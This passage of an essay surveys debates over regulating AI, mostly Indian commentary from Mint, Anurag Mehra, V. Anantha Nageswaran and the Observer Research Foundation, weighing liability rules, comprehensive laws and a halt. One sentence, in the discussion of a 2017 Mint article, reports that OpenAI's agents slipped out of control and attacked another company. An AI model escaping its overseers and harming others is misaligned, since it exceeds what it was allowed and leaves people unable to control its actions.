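The drawbacks of a rule are also easy to underestimate. Companies organise themselves around the first rules a government writes, and officials find those rules hard to undo even after the technology has changed. This is the best reason for waiting, and it applies most to broad laws. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who takes this argument seriously, still favours some action now. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he recommends cheap, targeted and technical measures. Against biological misuse, he recommends several imperfect checks in a row, so that if a bad actor gets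 past one, the next may catch them.

Sceptics about superintelligence need not be indifferent either. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport flatly denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build it, so in his view p is close to zero for the disaster Hinton fears. He still thinks the attempt can do damage, which means h is not close to zero.

The headline of Mint's October article is right, then, about liability, audits and incident reporting, but it would be wrong about a halt. A government can act on a halt without a consensus, but it has to bet that one side of the debate is right.

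Three weeks later, after a burst of government announcements, Mint published another unsigned piece. *Global AI policymakers may need a hubris check* (2023) complains that governments seemed keener to become the "alpha custodians" of AI than to balance guard-rails with innovation. Its examples include President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which was meant to ensure that America "leads the way", and the "world-first" agreement that Britain announced at its Bletchley Park summit two days later. The piece credits governments with putting pressure on the companies, but objects to the boasting and to snappy regulation of something so complex. Although this looks at first like the opposite of the earlier advice, a government can follow both by starting early with modest rules. It is unknown whether D'Monte would have given either.

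### India's own argument

In April 2023, the Indian government said that it would not regulate AI, because it wanted to encourage innovation and perhaps make India a world leader. Two months later, the IT ministry indicated that it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act. Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, whose article was reprinted in Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), called this a U-turn by the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar.

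Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the Indian government to take its time, since a comprehensive law would probably soon be out of date. This is the clearest Indian case against the Mint headline, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Mehra objects to a comprehensive law passed in a hurry. That objection is much weaker against a rule that makes a company pay for the harm it causes, because such a rule doesn't have to describe the technology.

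V. Anantha Nageswaran, India's chief economic adviser, was more worried. In May 2023 he and Aparajita Tripathi had written in Mint about the effect of AI on creativity and on decisions made without a human conscience, but they thought people were survivors and would probably outlive the predicted doomsday. In August, the film *Oppenheimer* made them return to the question, as they explain in *Artificial vs human intelligence* (Nageswaran and Tripathi, 2023). The film is a reminder that clever people have built things they then could not control, though it is not evidence about neural networks.

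According to the line under the headline of Nageswaran and Tripathi's article, extinction depends on how far "we allow such technology to enslave us". Hinton and Bengio would probably agree that people have that choice now, but they feared that people would at some point lose it.

Others thought the whole subject was a distraction. O'Shaughnessy (2023), writing from the Carnegie Endowment's Washington office, argued that September in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that the risks of AI, and the policies to deal with them, are often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Mint had run a similar argument in August 2017, in an article now on the website of the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Its author was more concerned about surveillance and predictive policing, and did not want theoretical talk of existential risk to distract policymakers from them. The article said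 AI would not go "rogue" and turn on humans, "at least in the near future". That qualification was wise, because nine years later OpenAI's agents slipped out of control and attacked another company, although this was far from turning on humanity.

*Why artificial intelligence needs new name, better regulation*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, makes a more practical version of the complaint. It argues that fear of AGI makes AGI seem like the only AI worth worrying about and pushes the need for policy to "an undefined date". It proposes talking about "automated or unsupervised decision systems" instead. A new name would help a legislator regulate automated decisions about loans, for example, but it would do nothing about a system that really was becoming more general, and might make one easier to overlook.

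Mint's October writer and the think tank both want governments to act now, but the Mint writer would let the argument about AGI continue alongside that work, while the think tank would rather talk about something else. The Mint position seems better. Present harms are reason enough to act, and a government that had stopped discussing AGI altogether would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

In practice, India mostly waited. The Carnegie Endowment (November 2024) reported that the government was cautious and still building consensus. The IT ministry preferred a "light touch", while a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention" and another key official complained that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks.

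In 2025 the government drafted rules for AI-generated content on online platforms without needing a theory of AGI or an answer to who is right about extinction. Singhal (2025), in *Draft rules for AI content do little to protect consumers*, still thought the government had missed the main problem, which he said was customer-facing companies' use of AI against Indian consumers.

### The newsletter of 2026

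D'Monte was still writing about AI for Mint in early 2026. Reletter's directory entry *Mint Tech & AI* lists him as a writer of the paper's twice-weekly newsletter, alongside Jas Bardia and Shouvik Das. One issue from those months covers chatbots that confidently invent facts and can fool even experts, and another covers how AI agents are changing an internet that used to depend on people searching, writing and editing. Both subjects are much closer to present harms than to extinction.

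A third issue covers the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Its opening, reposted in TelecomLive's *India AI Summit*, describes an expo that began on 16 February and was intended to make India the AI voice of the Global South, through inclusive policy built on open-source models and public digital infrastructure. The headline, "Ops need to match Optics", suggests that the writer wanted more delivery and less display. Mint's unnamed writer had made much the same complaint about Washington and London in 2023.

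None of these issues has an individual byline, and the newsletter's writers may not agree with one another. Das, for example, calls himself an "AI optimist" in his profile, while D'Monte's profile lists his subjects and jobs without taking a side. The three issues therefore don't show that D'Monte had settled on present harms and lost interest in extinction. They also can't show that his view had changed, because he didn't state his earlier view in the articles he signed in 2023.
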